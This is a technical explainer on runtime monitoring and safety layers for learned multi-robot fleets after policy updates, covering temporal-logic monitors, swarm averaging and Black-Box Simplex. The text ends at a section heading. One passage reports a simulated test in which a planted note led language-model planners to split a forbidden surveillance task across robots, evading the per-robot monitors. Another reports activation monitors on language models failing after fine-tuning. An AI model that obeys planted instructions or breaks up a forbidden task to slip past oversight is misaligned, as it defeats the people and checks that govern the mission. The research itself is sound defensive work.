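# Runtime verification of safety envelopes for learned multi-robot systems after policy updates

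## What is a safety envelope for a group of robots, and what does a policy update change?

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that work in the same space, such as carts on a warehouse floor, drones on a search or driverless taxis in a city. In many of these systems, a neural network now chooses how each robot moves. This network is an example of a policy, a learned function that maps what a robot observes to what it does. Engineers train the policy before the robots go into service and often change it afterwards by retraining it, fine-tuning it on new data or letting it learn during operation. A policy update is any such change to the parameters of the deployed policy.

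While they work, the robots must not come too close to one another, drive too fast or, in some applications, lose radio contact. The safety envelope is the set of situations in which the group respects all of these limits. Runtime verification means checking whether the robots' current behavior satisfies a precisely stated property, such as "no two robots come within 0.6 m of each other". A policy update complicates both, because much of the evidence that a group stays inside its envelope concerns one particular policy.

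### Two fleets that change in service

In mid-2025, Amazon introduced DeepFleet, an AI model meant to coordinate robot traffic across its warehouses and cut travel time by 10%. The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025), only presents four models that forecast how a fleet will move, as a foundation for congestion forecasts, routing and rescheduling. The model that did best on most measures has 97 million parameters and was trained on about 5 million robot-hours of warehouse data. It predicts each robot's next action from that robot's recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. In 60-second forecasts on test data from seven warehouse floors, its predicted positions were off by 8.7 m on average, even after the evaluation aligned the predicted and actual tracks in time. These forecasts may be accurate enough to predict a traffic jam, but they could not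 support a claim that two carts will stay half a metre apart.

Durham (2025) wrote in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, "We still have a lot to figure out." According to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), DeepFleet was coordinating traffic inside Amazon's warehouses by October 2026, though it is unclear how much of the steering the learned models do. Amazon says the system "learns and improves over time" but gives no schedule for its updates.

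Waymo's driverless taxis provide a little more evidence of how quickly software changes. They are more a fleet than a team, since each car follows its own route, but cars with the same software do meet in traffic. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) calls the driving software "constantly learning" and describes a readiness review with twelve acceptance criteria. The review comes before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle platforms, so it does not follow a fixed schedule. Waymo (2023) wrote that a single update sometimes resolves what was a challenge a couple of weeks before.

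In an emergency, the interval shrinks to hours. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car met a flooded stretch of road, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for such water without fully stopping. All of them had an interim software update by the day of the incident, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The measures that day tightened weather restrictions and changed maps, so they show how fast a change can reach a whole fleet, but not how often the learned networks change. The fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by the end of November, when Waymo recalled all of them because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

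### The closed loop

A little notation makes it easier to say what an update does to a group. Number the robots from 1 to N. The state of robot i, written xᵢ, holds what matters for its motion, at least its position and velocity. The joint state x = (x₁, x₂, …) lists the states of all N robots together. At every time step the following happens for each robot:

- its sensors deliver an observation, oᵢ = hᵢ(x), which usually covers only the nearby part of the joint state;
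- its policy turns the observation into a command, uᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ);
- its body moves, and the new state is xᵢ⁺ = fᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ, dᵢ), where dᵢ stands for disturbances such as a slippery floor.

The new states produce new observations, closing the loop. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the motion equation for the direct influence of other robots, such as the downwash one drone exerts on another. We can leave that term out for carts on a floor, but the robots still depend on each other because each one observes the others and acts on what it sees.

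To see how, write out the motion of robot 2 in a group of two:

x₂⁺ = f₂(x₂, π₂(h₂(x₁, x₂)), d₂).

Robot 1 has to avoid robot 2, so this line is part of the description of robot 1's environment. The line contains x₁, which means that what robot 1 does now affects what robot 2 does next. It also contains π₂, so replacing π₂ with a new policy changes robot 1's environment even if robot 1 itself is unchanged. By contrast, retraining a single robot that works among walls and shelves leaves its environment the same. When all N robots in a group receive the same update, each robot changes at the same time as the N − 1 robots around it.

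How a group of robots makes decisions affects how a policy update reaches them. Garg and colleagues call a system centralised if one node collects all the data and decides for every robot, decentralised if each robot decides from its own sensors alone, and distributed if the robots also exchange messages. They warn that the literature uses "decentralised" and "distributed" almost interchangeably. A centralised system can switch from the old policy to the new one in a single step. If each robot carries its own copy of the policy, the copies may change at different times, creating a mixed fleet in which some robots temporarily run the old policy and others the new one.

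### From limits to an envelope

Some limits, such as a top speed or a minimum distance to a wall, apply to one robot at a time, and each robot can check them from its own state. Others apply only to the joint state of all the robots. Garg and colleagues give two examples: every pair of robots must stay a minimum distance apart, and the communication network must stay connected so that a message can travel from any robot to any other. The group is safe if, whenever its joint state starts inside the permitted set, it stays inside for all later time. Control theorists call this property forward invariance, and it is a much stronger requirement than being inside the set now.

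An illustrative example with round numbers shows the difference. Two robots drive straight at each other, each at 2 m/s. Each needs 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², and their centres must stay at least 0.6 m apart. While reacting, each robot covers 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m. Braking from speed v at a rate a takes a distance of v²/(2a), here 4/4 = 1.0 m. Both robots eat into the same gap, so they must start the manoeuvre when their centres are still

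2 × (0.2 + 1.0) + 0.6 = 3.0 m

apart. Suppose instead that they are 1 m apart and still at full speed. The separation limit holds at that instant, and no controller in the world can keep it from failing a moment later. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot systems, make the same point for one robot, which may be within its position limit and yet be moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

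So the set "centres at least 0.6 m apart" is not forward invariant for these robots. A smaller set is. Leave the reaction time aside for a moment, write D for the distance between the centres, and keep only those joint states in which

D ≥ 0.6 + v₁²/(2a) + v₂²/(2a).

At 2 m/s the right-hand side is 2.6 m. If both robots brake fully, D and the right-hand side shrink at the same rate, v₁ + v₂, so a pair on the edge of the set stays there until both robots stop, 0.6 m apart. The remaining 0.4 m of the 3.0 m covers the reaction time. A real installation would need more distance. Gao and colleagues describe the protective distance that the technical specification for collaborative industrial robots requires between a robot and a person. That distance also accounts for motion, reaction and stopping times, and it adds allowances for intrusion and uncertainty.

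In this calculation, the smaller set is invariant provided that both robots brake when they reach its edge. Whether they brake depends on their policies, or on any component that can override those policies.

### Proving, monitoring and enforcing

Engineers have three ways to connect an envelope with a running group, and they give different kinds of assurance.

A proof before deployment covers every run that a model of the system allows. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that model checking explores all possible executions of a discrete model and either confirms the property for all of them or returns a run that violates it. Falsification is weaker because it only searches for a violating run, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. For the two robots, a proof would establish that their centres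 never come closer than 0.6 m, from any permitted start and under any disturbance within stated bounds. Because the policies are part of the model, a proof about π₁ and π₂ does not cover their successors unless someone shows that the argument still holds.

Monitoring checks only the current run, rather than all possible runs. In the example, a monitor would measure the distance between the robots and raise an alarm at 3.0 m. It needs no model of the policy, which makes it attractive for systems that change. But an alarm doesn't stop the robots, and it may come too late to act on. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, two robots that fail to brake go from 3.0 m apart to 0.6 m apart in 0.6 s. A human supervisor who needs a second or two to take over would need the alarm at a much greater distance, where most encounters are harmless and most alarms would therefore be false.

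Enforcement can also intervene. A safety filter checks each command before the robot executes it and changes or replaces any command that would take the group out of the envelope. A backup controller takes over completely, typically to brake. According to Gao and colleagues, such interventions depend on a safe initial state, a correct model of the dynamics, fresh measurements, enough time to compute, and a safe command that the robot can carry out. A policy update can disturb some of these conditions, even though none of them explicitly refers to the policy.

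### What an update changes

A policy update does not change the envelope. The robots still need 0.6 m between them, and they still have the same brakes. But the safety evidence goes out of date, and two surveys from October 2026 hold that it does not automatically carry over to a new policy. Gao and colleagues write that safety claims "apply to specific policies, robot bodies, and operating conditions". Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Improves the Robot?* that safety evidence does not necessarily transfer along with a capability. Gao and colleagues draw their detailed evidence mainly from manipulation, typically a robot arm handling objects, so their warning is best read as a minimum for groups of robots.

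The commands change first. The new policy may respond differently to the same observation, if only slightly. Suppose engineers retrain the two robots to brake more gently, at 1.6 m/s², because hard stops were shaking their loads. The braking distance rises from 1.0 m to 1.25 m, so the robots must now start the manoeuvre at 2 × (0.2 + 1.25) + 0.6 = 3.5 m. If they still start it at 3.0 m, their centres would end up 0.1 m apart, and robots of any ordinary size would collide. The update could cause this collision even though it improves task performance by most measures.

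Different commands lead the robots to different places. A policy that has found a faster route may send them through a narrow aisle that the old one avoided. Months of accident-free operation under the old policy are then little evidence that the new one is safe, because the robots never entered that aisle. Checking that the new policy can still do everything the old one could is not enough either. Zhou and colleagues cite simulated benchmarks in which methods that reduced forgetting did not reliably preserve safety, while stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour could lower the success rate at the task. They recommend evaluating the updated policy in both the previous and the current operating conditions.

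In a group, a policy update can also change how the other robots react, which evidence from single robots doesn't cover. Suppose that, with the original numbers, only robot 2 is updated. Its new policy has learned to hold its speed because the other side always gave way in training. Robot 1 still runs the old policy and starts the manoeuvre at 3.0 m, as it should. About 0.7 s later the centres are less than 0.6 m apart, with robot 1 still braking. The 3.0 m distance was based on the other robot braking too, so the fault was not in robot 1's policy or the tests it had passed. Updating both robots together would remove this mismatch, but the two new policies may never have met outside a simulator.

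Finally, a policy update can leave the safeguards poorly matched to the policy. The 3.0 m threshold, which was right for robots that brake at 2 m/s², is too short for robots that brake more gently, even though the monitor's code and sensors work as well as before. Learned monitors are even more vulnerable to updates, because some of them detect trouble from the policy network's internal features, which change when the network is retrained. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for recalibration on data from the updated system. They warn against just raising the alarm threshold when a new policy triggers too many interventions, since that can hide a decline in safety. Filters can also hide a decline, because a group that stays inside its envelope only because the filter corrects it every few seconds looks the same from the outside as a group that needs no correction. Engineers can tell the two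 apart only if the logs record both the commands the policy proposed and the commands the robots carried out.

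## What can a monitor establish while the robots are running?

A monitor has data only from the run so far, which limits the verdicts it can return. How much this matters depends on how engineers write the property and which signals the monitor receives.

### From a formula to a margin

Engineers often write such properties in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Its smallest formulas compare a quantity with a threshold, such as D ≥ 0.6 for the distance D between two robots' centres. Temporal operators then fix when the comparison has to hold. "Always", written □, means at every moment, and "eventually", written ◇, means at one moment or more. Both can carry a time interval in seconds. The two robots of the previous section might have these formulas:

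- □ (D ≥ 0.6): the centres always stay at least 0.6 m apart.
- ◇[0, 30] (g ≤ 0.5): within 30 s, robot 1 comes within 0.5 m of its goal, where g is its distance from the goal.

STL also gives each formula a robustness value, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates it. For D ≥ 0.6, the margin at any moment is D − 0.6. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its interval, because one bad moment violates the formula, and "eventually" takes the largest, because one good moment satisfies it. "And" takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) calls this max/min scheme the most common one in testing and monitoring. A positive value means the run satisfies the formula, a negative value means it doesn't, and zero is inconclusive.

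Suppose the two robots pass each other at a crossing while a monitor reads their separation every half second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation D (m) | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Margin D − 0.6 (m) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Smallest margin so far (m) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Over these readings, the separation formula has a robustness of 0.3 m. If the fourth reading had been 0.5 m, the robustness would have dropped to −0.1 m, and no later reading could have raised it. The monitor needs to store only the smallest margin so far. For the goal formula, it stores the largest value of 0.5 − g so far, which turns positive as soon as robot 1 comes within half a metre of its goal. Tools such as *RTAMT* (2020) generate these monitors automatically from the formulas.

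However, the monitor can miss violations that occur between readings. When RTAMT evaluates a formula over continuous time, it treats each signal as constant between samples, even though the robots may be moving. If the separation can change by up to 4 m/s, it could fall as much as 1 m below the lower of two readings taken half a second apart. Taking readings every 0.1 s reduces this to 0.2 m, so the monitor would have to test for a separation of 0.8 m to guarantee 0.6 m.

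### True, false or undecided

While the robots are running, a monitor returns one of three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "undecided" if the answer still depends on what happens next.

The separation formula becomes false as soon as the robots come too close, and nothing they do later can change that. It never becomes true while they keep working, because they could still come too close later. Even after a thousand hours without a violation, the verdict is still "undecided". The goal formula, by contrast, becomes true when robot 1 arrives and becomes false only if the 30 s pass first.

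Manganaris and colleagues use the standard names "safety" and "guarantee" for these two kinds of formula. Their example of a robot in an office building includes a third kind, called recurrence, which requires the robot to keep visiting two offices forever. No finite run can show whether the robot meets or violates this requirement. An engineer who wants a verdict has to add a deadline, such as a visit to each office every ten minutes.

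A monitor can bound a run's final robustness even while the verdict is undecided. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) formalised how to evaluate unfinished runs, including their margins. In the table, the final robustness after the fourth reading must lie between −0.6 m and 0.3 m, with the lower bound set by the fact that a distance cannot be negative. The paper also used early verdicts to stop computationally demanding simulations, which saved far more computation than the monitoring required.

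Engineers can avoid inconclusive verdicts by restricting the formulas. RTAMT supports one fragment of STL that refers only to the past and another that looks a fixed time ahead. A monitor can determine at every sample whether the robots kept their distance for the last ten minutes, but that verdict doesn't guarantee that they will keep it for the next minute. Any guarantee about an unlimited future requires a proof about the policy or about a component that can override it.

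### What one robot can check

A hundred robots form 4,950 pairs, but no single monitor has to compare all the distances. If each robot measures the distance to the neighbours it sees, and its sensors reach far enough, the group checks every pair that matters without sending a message. Other limits can't be divided among the robots this way. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rules for a robot mission by who can decide whether they hold, and several rows of this table come from its catalogue.

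| Property | What the check needs |
|---|---|
| Top speed; staying out of a forbidden area | The robot's own state |
| Minimum distance to neighbours | The robot's own sensors, if nothing blocks their view |
| At most k robots in one zone | Reports from the robots near the zone |
| A connected radio network | A list of working links from every robot |
| A limit on the group's total radio emissions | Reports from every robot |

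Kekatos and colleagues make a coordinator for each squad responsible for the separation between robots. In a warehouse, this would help where shelves hide two carts from each other until they meet at a corner.

### Monitoring a swarm through averages

Robots can check a group property without sending all their positions to one computer. In *Distributed Monitoring of Robot Swarms with Swarm Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan and Julius, 2020), each robot monitors the whole group by communicating with one neighbour at a time. The paper's language, SwarmSTL, applies the operators of signal temporal logic (STL) to features of the swarm rather than to single robots.

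A feature is a polynomial in a robot's position, averaged over all robots. Averaging the x- and y-coordinates gives the swarm's centre, and averaging their squares helps describe how far the robots spread. A simple formula, such as "the centre lies east of the loading dock", compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

No robot knows these averages, so each one has to estimate them. It first estimates its own position with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction from its last movement command with a noisy measurement. In every time slot, two robots then exchange their estimates of the swarm feature. Robot i, talking to robot j, updates its estimate ζᵢ as follows:

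ζᵢ(k+1) = ½ (ζᵢ(k) + ζⱼ(k)) + θᵢ(k+1) − θᵢ(k).

Here θᵢ is robot i's own contribution, such as its estimated x-coordinate, and k counts the time slots. If robot i's estimate of the average is 4 m and robot j's is 10 m, both estimates become 7 m. If robot i has also driven half a metre forward, its estimate becomes 7.5 m. Averaging two estimates leaves the sum of all the estimates unchanged, and each robot adds its own movement once. The mean of the estimates therefore keeps following the true average, apart from errors in the robots' position estimates.

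Individual robots can still be wrong, and Yan and Julius derive an upper bound, ρ, on the expected error. Initial disagreement shrinks at a rate that depends on which robots can communicate with each other. Some error remains as long as the robots move, because every movement creates new disagreement. The bound depends on the robots' maximum speed but not on the commands they follow, so it should remain valid after a policy update if the top speed, sensors and communication links stay the same.

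The final step turns this bound into a confidence level. By Markov's inequality, an error whose average is at most ρ exceeds a margin m with probability at most ρ/m. If a robot's own estimate satisfies a simple formula with margin m, its confidence that the swarm satisfies it is therefore at least 1 − ρ/m. With ρ = 0.5 m, a margin of 5 m gives 90% confidence and a margin of 1 m gives 50%. For "A and B", the combined confidence is the sum of the two minus 1, so 90% and 90% give 80%. When the same rule is applied to "always", confidence falls with each added time slot. Ten slots at 99% each give 90%, and a hundred give 0%.

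In 2020, Yan and Julius tested the method in one simulation, in which ten robots carried supplies from a warehouse to four regions. A formula limited each stay in the warehouse to 1,000 time slots. While the swarm was away from the warehouse, the robots' confidence that it was obeying the rule stayed above 90%. When it later stayed too long, their confidence fell to 0. The Kalman filter also made the estimates more accurate.

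A confidence of 0 is ambiguous, though, because a robot also reports it when the margin is too small to support a conclusion. *RobTL* (2022), a logic for systems whose behaviour engineers estimate by sampling, separates these cases by returning "unknown" when the threshold lies inside the estimate's confidence interval. Two other limits matter more for a safety envelope. SwarmSTL's error bound assumes a fixed communication network, so it does not apply to robots that drive in and out of radio range. An average can also hide the distance between the closest pair, so two of the ten robots could collide while the centre of the swarm stayed where it should be.

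### When messages are late or missing

Late or lost messages can make a monitor give a definite verdict that is wrong. If a robot is driving at 2 m/s, a position that is 0.3 s old may be off by 0.6 m, so two such robots may be 1.2 m closer together than the monitor computes. The monitor can subtract this amount from the margin before giving a verdict, but then it will leave many harmless encounters undecided.

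The effect of a lost message depends on the property being monitored. Suppose a zone allows at most two robots and three drive in. If one robot's report is lost, the monitor counts two and misses the violation. If the robots must instead visit every room in a building, a lost report makes the monitor treat a visited room as unvisited and raise a false alarm.

Kekatos and colleagues designed their framework, published in July 2026, for this problem, with one monitor on each robot, one for each squad and one for the whole mission. The squad's coordinator numbers and time-stamps the robots' reports before passing them on, so a gap in the numbers shows that a report was lost. A separate clock keeps running at the mission monitor, so the monitor can distinguish a robot that has gone silent from one that has nothing to report. Every verdict states whether the monitor found a violation and how complete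 the evidence is. If the evidence is incomplete, "no violation" becomes "unknown". A violation with intact evidence stands because, for the properties they consider, a missing message can hide a violation but cannot create one.

The main test was a simulated reconnaissance mission with three aerial robots and one ground robot. Language models assigned the tasks, while conventional controllers handled navigation and collision avoidance. The mission rules prohibited the group from compiling a complete profile of a protected site, but a planted note led the language models to split this job among the four robots. Each robot's share was permitted, so the monitors on the robots detected no violations. The mission monitor detected three: the profile, excessive total radio emissions and an unauthorised entry into a zone.

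In two repeats of the mission, one with a lost message and one with a jammed robot, an ordinary central monitor wrongly cleared three violations that the new framework marked as "unknown". Over four types of mission, the central monitor gave nine false all-clears and the framework gave none.

The framework's own fault-free run defined the correct answers for these scores, so it could not have missed anything in that run. "Unknown" is also much less useful than a detection, and with one robot jammed, the framework confirmed only one of the three violations. Kekatos and colleagues describe the results as controlled experiments rather than a measure of accuracy in the field.

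Messages typically took 3.7 ms to pass through the framework, and 42 ms when the link dropped 10% of them. In 42 ms, two robots closing at 4 m/s come about 0.17 m closer. Recognising a silent robot took much longer, about 4 s with a timeout of 5 s, and a timeout of 2 s produced nearly three false reports of silence per mission. A 4 s delay is good enough for mission rules, but two carts heading for each other would have collided long before the framework recognised that one was silent.

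### Warning in time to brake

Even a monitor with perfect data can warn too late. The two robots in the previous section must start to brake when they are 3.0 m apart, but at that distance the separation formula still has a margin of 2.4 m. If the monitor warns only when the margin reaches zero, the robots can no longer brake in time.

One remedy is to monitor a stricter formula that includes the stopping distances. Another is predictive monitoring. At every step, the monitor uses a model to compute where the robots may go next from their current joint state, then checks whether any of those futures, combined with the observed past, violates the formula. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) addresses formulas in which one temporal operator is nested inside another, such as "after every call, a robot always arrives within ten seconds".

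At full speed, the two robots go from 3.0 m apart to the 0.6 m limit in 0.6 s, so a monitor that assumes constant speed must look at least that far ahead. If computing and sending the warning takes another 0.3 s, the robots come 1.2 m closer in that time, so the warning must start at 4.2 m, which requires looking 0.9 s ahead. Looking further ahead gives more time to react but also produces more false alarms.

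The choice of prediction model matters a great deal after a policy update. A model based only on physical limits, such as top speed and maximum acceleration, covers any policy that respects those limits, but it raises many alarms because it must allow for the worst the robots could do. A model of how the robots usually behave raises fewer alarms, but it reflects their behavior under the old policy. The same is true of a learned traffic forecast like DeepFleet's.

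Many monitors for learned policies don't predict in this sense. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which looks for erratic changes in a policy's actions and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. It aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, trained a monitor to give earlier alarms for robot arms. On a set of long simulated tasks, it flagged 48% of failing runs before the time at which the fastest successful run would have ended. They note that even these alarms may come after the failure has become unrecoverable. A warning for a moving robot is useful only if the robot can still brake in time, so engineers should measure how early the warning comes relative to the last moment for braking.

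### What still works after a policy update

A monitor of physical quantities or reported actions keeps its meaning when the policy changes. A distance of 0.6 m, for example, is the same whichever network controls the robots. Kekatos and colleagues describe a separate study that exposed seven language-model planners to the planted instructions. The planners reacted differently, but the mission monitor caught every forbidden split they produced, which it is guaranteed to do once the relevant reports arrive. An update can still make a warning distance too short, as the example of gentler braking showed, but engineers can recalculate that distance from the new braking rate.

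Other monitors depend on the policy network itself, and some of these read its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce for each input. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a simple version. After training, engineers run the training data through the network and record each neuron's smallest and largest values. During operation, the monitor raises a warning when a value falls outside its neuron's recorded range.

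A monitor that checks neuron values against previously recorded ranges relies on the network's weights staying fixed. If a neuron ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 before retraining and now ranges from 2 to 3 for the same scenes, the monitor will raise constant alarms. Worse, unfamiliar scenes may now produce values inside the old range and trigger no alarm. Monitors based on neuron activity can be hard to tune even without an update. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), one that recorded which neurons were on or off flagged about 33% of traffic-sign images, although the network misclassified only about 3%.

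Monitors that check whether inputs are typical can also go out of date after a policy update. One design in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) trains a small network to imitate a frozen one on data from successful runs. Their outputs usually match in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones, so a difference serves as a warning. But both networks take as input the policy's internal summary of what the robot sees, which retraining can change. Even a monitor that reads raw camera images may go out of date because, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, a policy's actions help determine what it will observe next. In a group, the neighbours' actions also affect what a robot observes. If the neighbours receive a new policy and start passing more closely, the monitor on a robot that still runs the old policy may raise alarms because the robot's surroundings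 have become unfamiliar.

Jadhav and colleagues used real robot data to measure how much worse such a monitor can become at separating failing runs from successful ones. They replayed 434 recorded runs of single robot arms with four learned policies and switched the task and the policy's weights without signalling the switch to the monitor. Their measure is the chance that a failing run receives a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A monitor that no longer learned averaged 0.62 before the switch and 0.536 after it. For one of the four policies, the score hardly changed. Since every switch changed both the task and the weights, the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from the weights alone.

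Their remedy was to refit only the monitor's last layer after each run, based on whether the run had succeeded. This raised the average score after a switch to 0.656, but the improvement was not immediate. In the first ten runs after a switch, the refitted monitor scored 0.53, the same as the one that had stopped learning. By runs 21 to 30, it scored 0.71, against 0.51 for the other monitor. Twenty labelled runs are easy to collect for an arm that occasionally drops a cup, but with carts that might collide, the monitor would have to learn from the failures it is meant to prevent.

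Language models provide cleaner evidence about the weights. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple monitors on the activations of two models, then retested the monitors on the same data after different updates to the models. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in accuracy in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, and made about one monitor in seven unusable. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, caused a large drop in only about 2% of cases. The failure rate also depended on what the monitor looked for. Monitors for private data had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for monitors for refusals.

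Most of the information lost to the old monitors was still in the network. When Duan trained new monitors on the updated activations, they typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. An even easier repair kept the old monitor and ran the same unlabelled inputs through the old and new models to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The method is attractive for robots because it needs no examples of failures, but its success with two language models doesn't establish that it works for robot policies. Engineers would also have to keep the old network.

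Refitting the monitor can take longer than the update. In experiments with image classifiers, *Into the Unknown* (2020) reports an average of 257 s to retrain one network and 2,477 s to retrain its monitor. On a set of traffic signs, however, retraining the monitor took slightly less time than retraining the network.

A monitor that reads the policy's actions instead of its activations may avoid some of this work. *ActProbe* (2026) used such a monitor, without retraining it, to stop failing runs early while fine-tuning a robot policy in simulation. Training became faster and final performance didn't drop, which is indirect evidence that the monitor remained useful as the policy changed. But the test covered only one policy learning one task, and an update meant to change how a robot moves could also change which actions are normal.

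## Can a runtime safety layer protect the group whatever the new policy does?

A safety layer is a safety filter or a backup controller with its switching logic. Unlike a monitor, which can only warn, it can intervene. If it stops every dangerous command, the policy doesn't have to be safe, and engineers can replace it without proving anything about the new one. This is the strongest case for a guarantee that survives policy updates, and the mathematics behind it is sound. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about speeds, sensors and neighbours, and a new policy can break some of them.

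### Simplex and the problem of switching in time

The idea of a runtime safety layer is older than learned robot policies. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler backup controller before the unproven one can cause a violation. A 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented Simplex as a way to make "online control system upgrades" safe.

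The decision module doesn't require any information about the unproven controller's internals, but the designers must prove that the backup controller is safe and that the switch happens early enough. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that no direct method for this exists when the system's dynamics or limits are nonlinear.

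The safety layer has to switch to the backup controller while the group is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which that controller can keep it safe indefinitely. Many designs simulate the unproven controller a short way ahead and switch when the simulation predicts a violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with counterexamples that this rule is unsafe, because inertia and delays may already have made the violation unavoidable. For example, the two robots that approach each other at 2 m/s each need 3.0 m to react and stop, but a layer that simulates 0.4 s ahead would predict a violation of the 0.6 m limit only when they are 2.2 m apart.

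### Black-Box Simplex, step by step

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) introduces Black-Box Simplex, which does not require a proof that the backup controller is safe. Its decision module stores a checked plan, which is a sequence of commands for all the robots. A plan counts as permanently safe if the group stays inside its envelope while executing the sequence and then repeating the last command forever, under any disturbance the model allows. For warehouse carts, a plan could be as simple as "brake, brake, brake, stand still".

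The following happens at every time step:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a full sequence that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe, for example with all the carts at rest.
3. The decision module checks the sequence by simulation. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays in memory.
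4. The robots carry out the first command of the stored plan, and the decision module keeps the rest. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.
5. The robots reach a new state, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose two carts are approaching each other and the policy proposes to keep going for one more step. The simulation shows that they could still stop 0.7 m apart afterwards, so they keep going, and the stored plan is now to brake after that step. At the next step, the policy proposes to keep going again, but the carts could then stop only 0.5 m apart. The decision module rejects the proposal, and the carts brake according to the stored plan, which passed the check at the previous step.

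The safety argument is by induction. If the stored plan is permanently safe now, the group will also have a permanently safe plan at the next step. This is because the decision module accepts a new plan only if it is permanently safe, and if it rejects the new plan, the rest of the old one after its first command is still permanently safe. A group that starts with a safe plan, such as standing still, therefore always has one. The policy and the backup controller only propose plans, so the argument holds even if both are wrong, and a policy update does not affect it.

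Safety alone is easy to guarantee, since a decision module that rejects every proposal keeps the carts safely parked. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, called transparency. The policy keeps full control if each of its commands leaves the group a way to stay safe and the backup controller and decision module always find that way. After an update, the safety theorem still applies, but the new policy may lose control much more often than the old one.

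The safety theorem assumes a correct decision module, meaning one that never accepts a plan that fails later. Miller and colleagues give Black-Box Simplex only a qualified rating for safety, and they also require that the safety controller can recover from every safe state. The theorem does not need this condition because its definition of a safe plan already covers the whole future, but an implementation has to check that future with a practical test.

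In their robot simulations, Sheikhi and colleagues require the robots to keep their distance throughout the plan and to end it on headings that do not cross. The heading test can miss a violation that happens after the plan ends. If two robots finish on parallel paths 1 m apart and the rear one is faster, it will pass 1 m from the other. The minimum distance in the experiments was 1.7. No violation occurred in the published runs, where the backup controller sent the robots outwards from a common centre, but a policy that drives robots in parallel lanes could lead to one.

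### Robots on a circle, aircraft in a ring

In the simulations, the robots started at rest on a circle, each with a target on the opposite side, so all the direct routes met in the middle. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller itself proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the group followed the stored plan to safety. In a harder run with twelve robots, the module rejected proposals ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724, just above the limit.

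The aircraft simulations used a detailed model of the F-16. The backup controller, which was known to be flawed, consisted of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier work had analysed that system mostly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 53 m apart, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 488 m apart. The required distance was 457 m. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the group protected by Black-Box Simplex kept the required distance with 15 cm to spare. The aircraft moved around each other as if in a roundabout, although nobody had programmed this.

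Both systems kept four aircraft safe, but the minimum separation was 1,628 m with the collision-avoidance networks alone and 488 m with Black-Box Simplex. Black-Box Simplex therefore interfered less with the direct routes than the networks it was built on.

These experiments support the claim that a system can be safe even if its parts are flawed. However, they did not test a policy update or a learned policy, since an optimiser steered the robots and an ordinary autopilot flew the aircraft. The argument for extending the claim to learned policies therefore depends on the theorem.

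Computing time could also limit the method. Checking seven robots took about 2 ms on a laptop, even with disturbances in the model. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, one processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could get only about 7 s ahead in the 2 s between decisions. If a check runs out of time, the group safely follows its stored plan, but the policy is no longer in control.

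### Overriding one robot at a time

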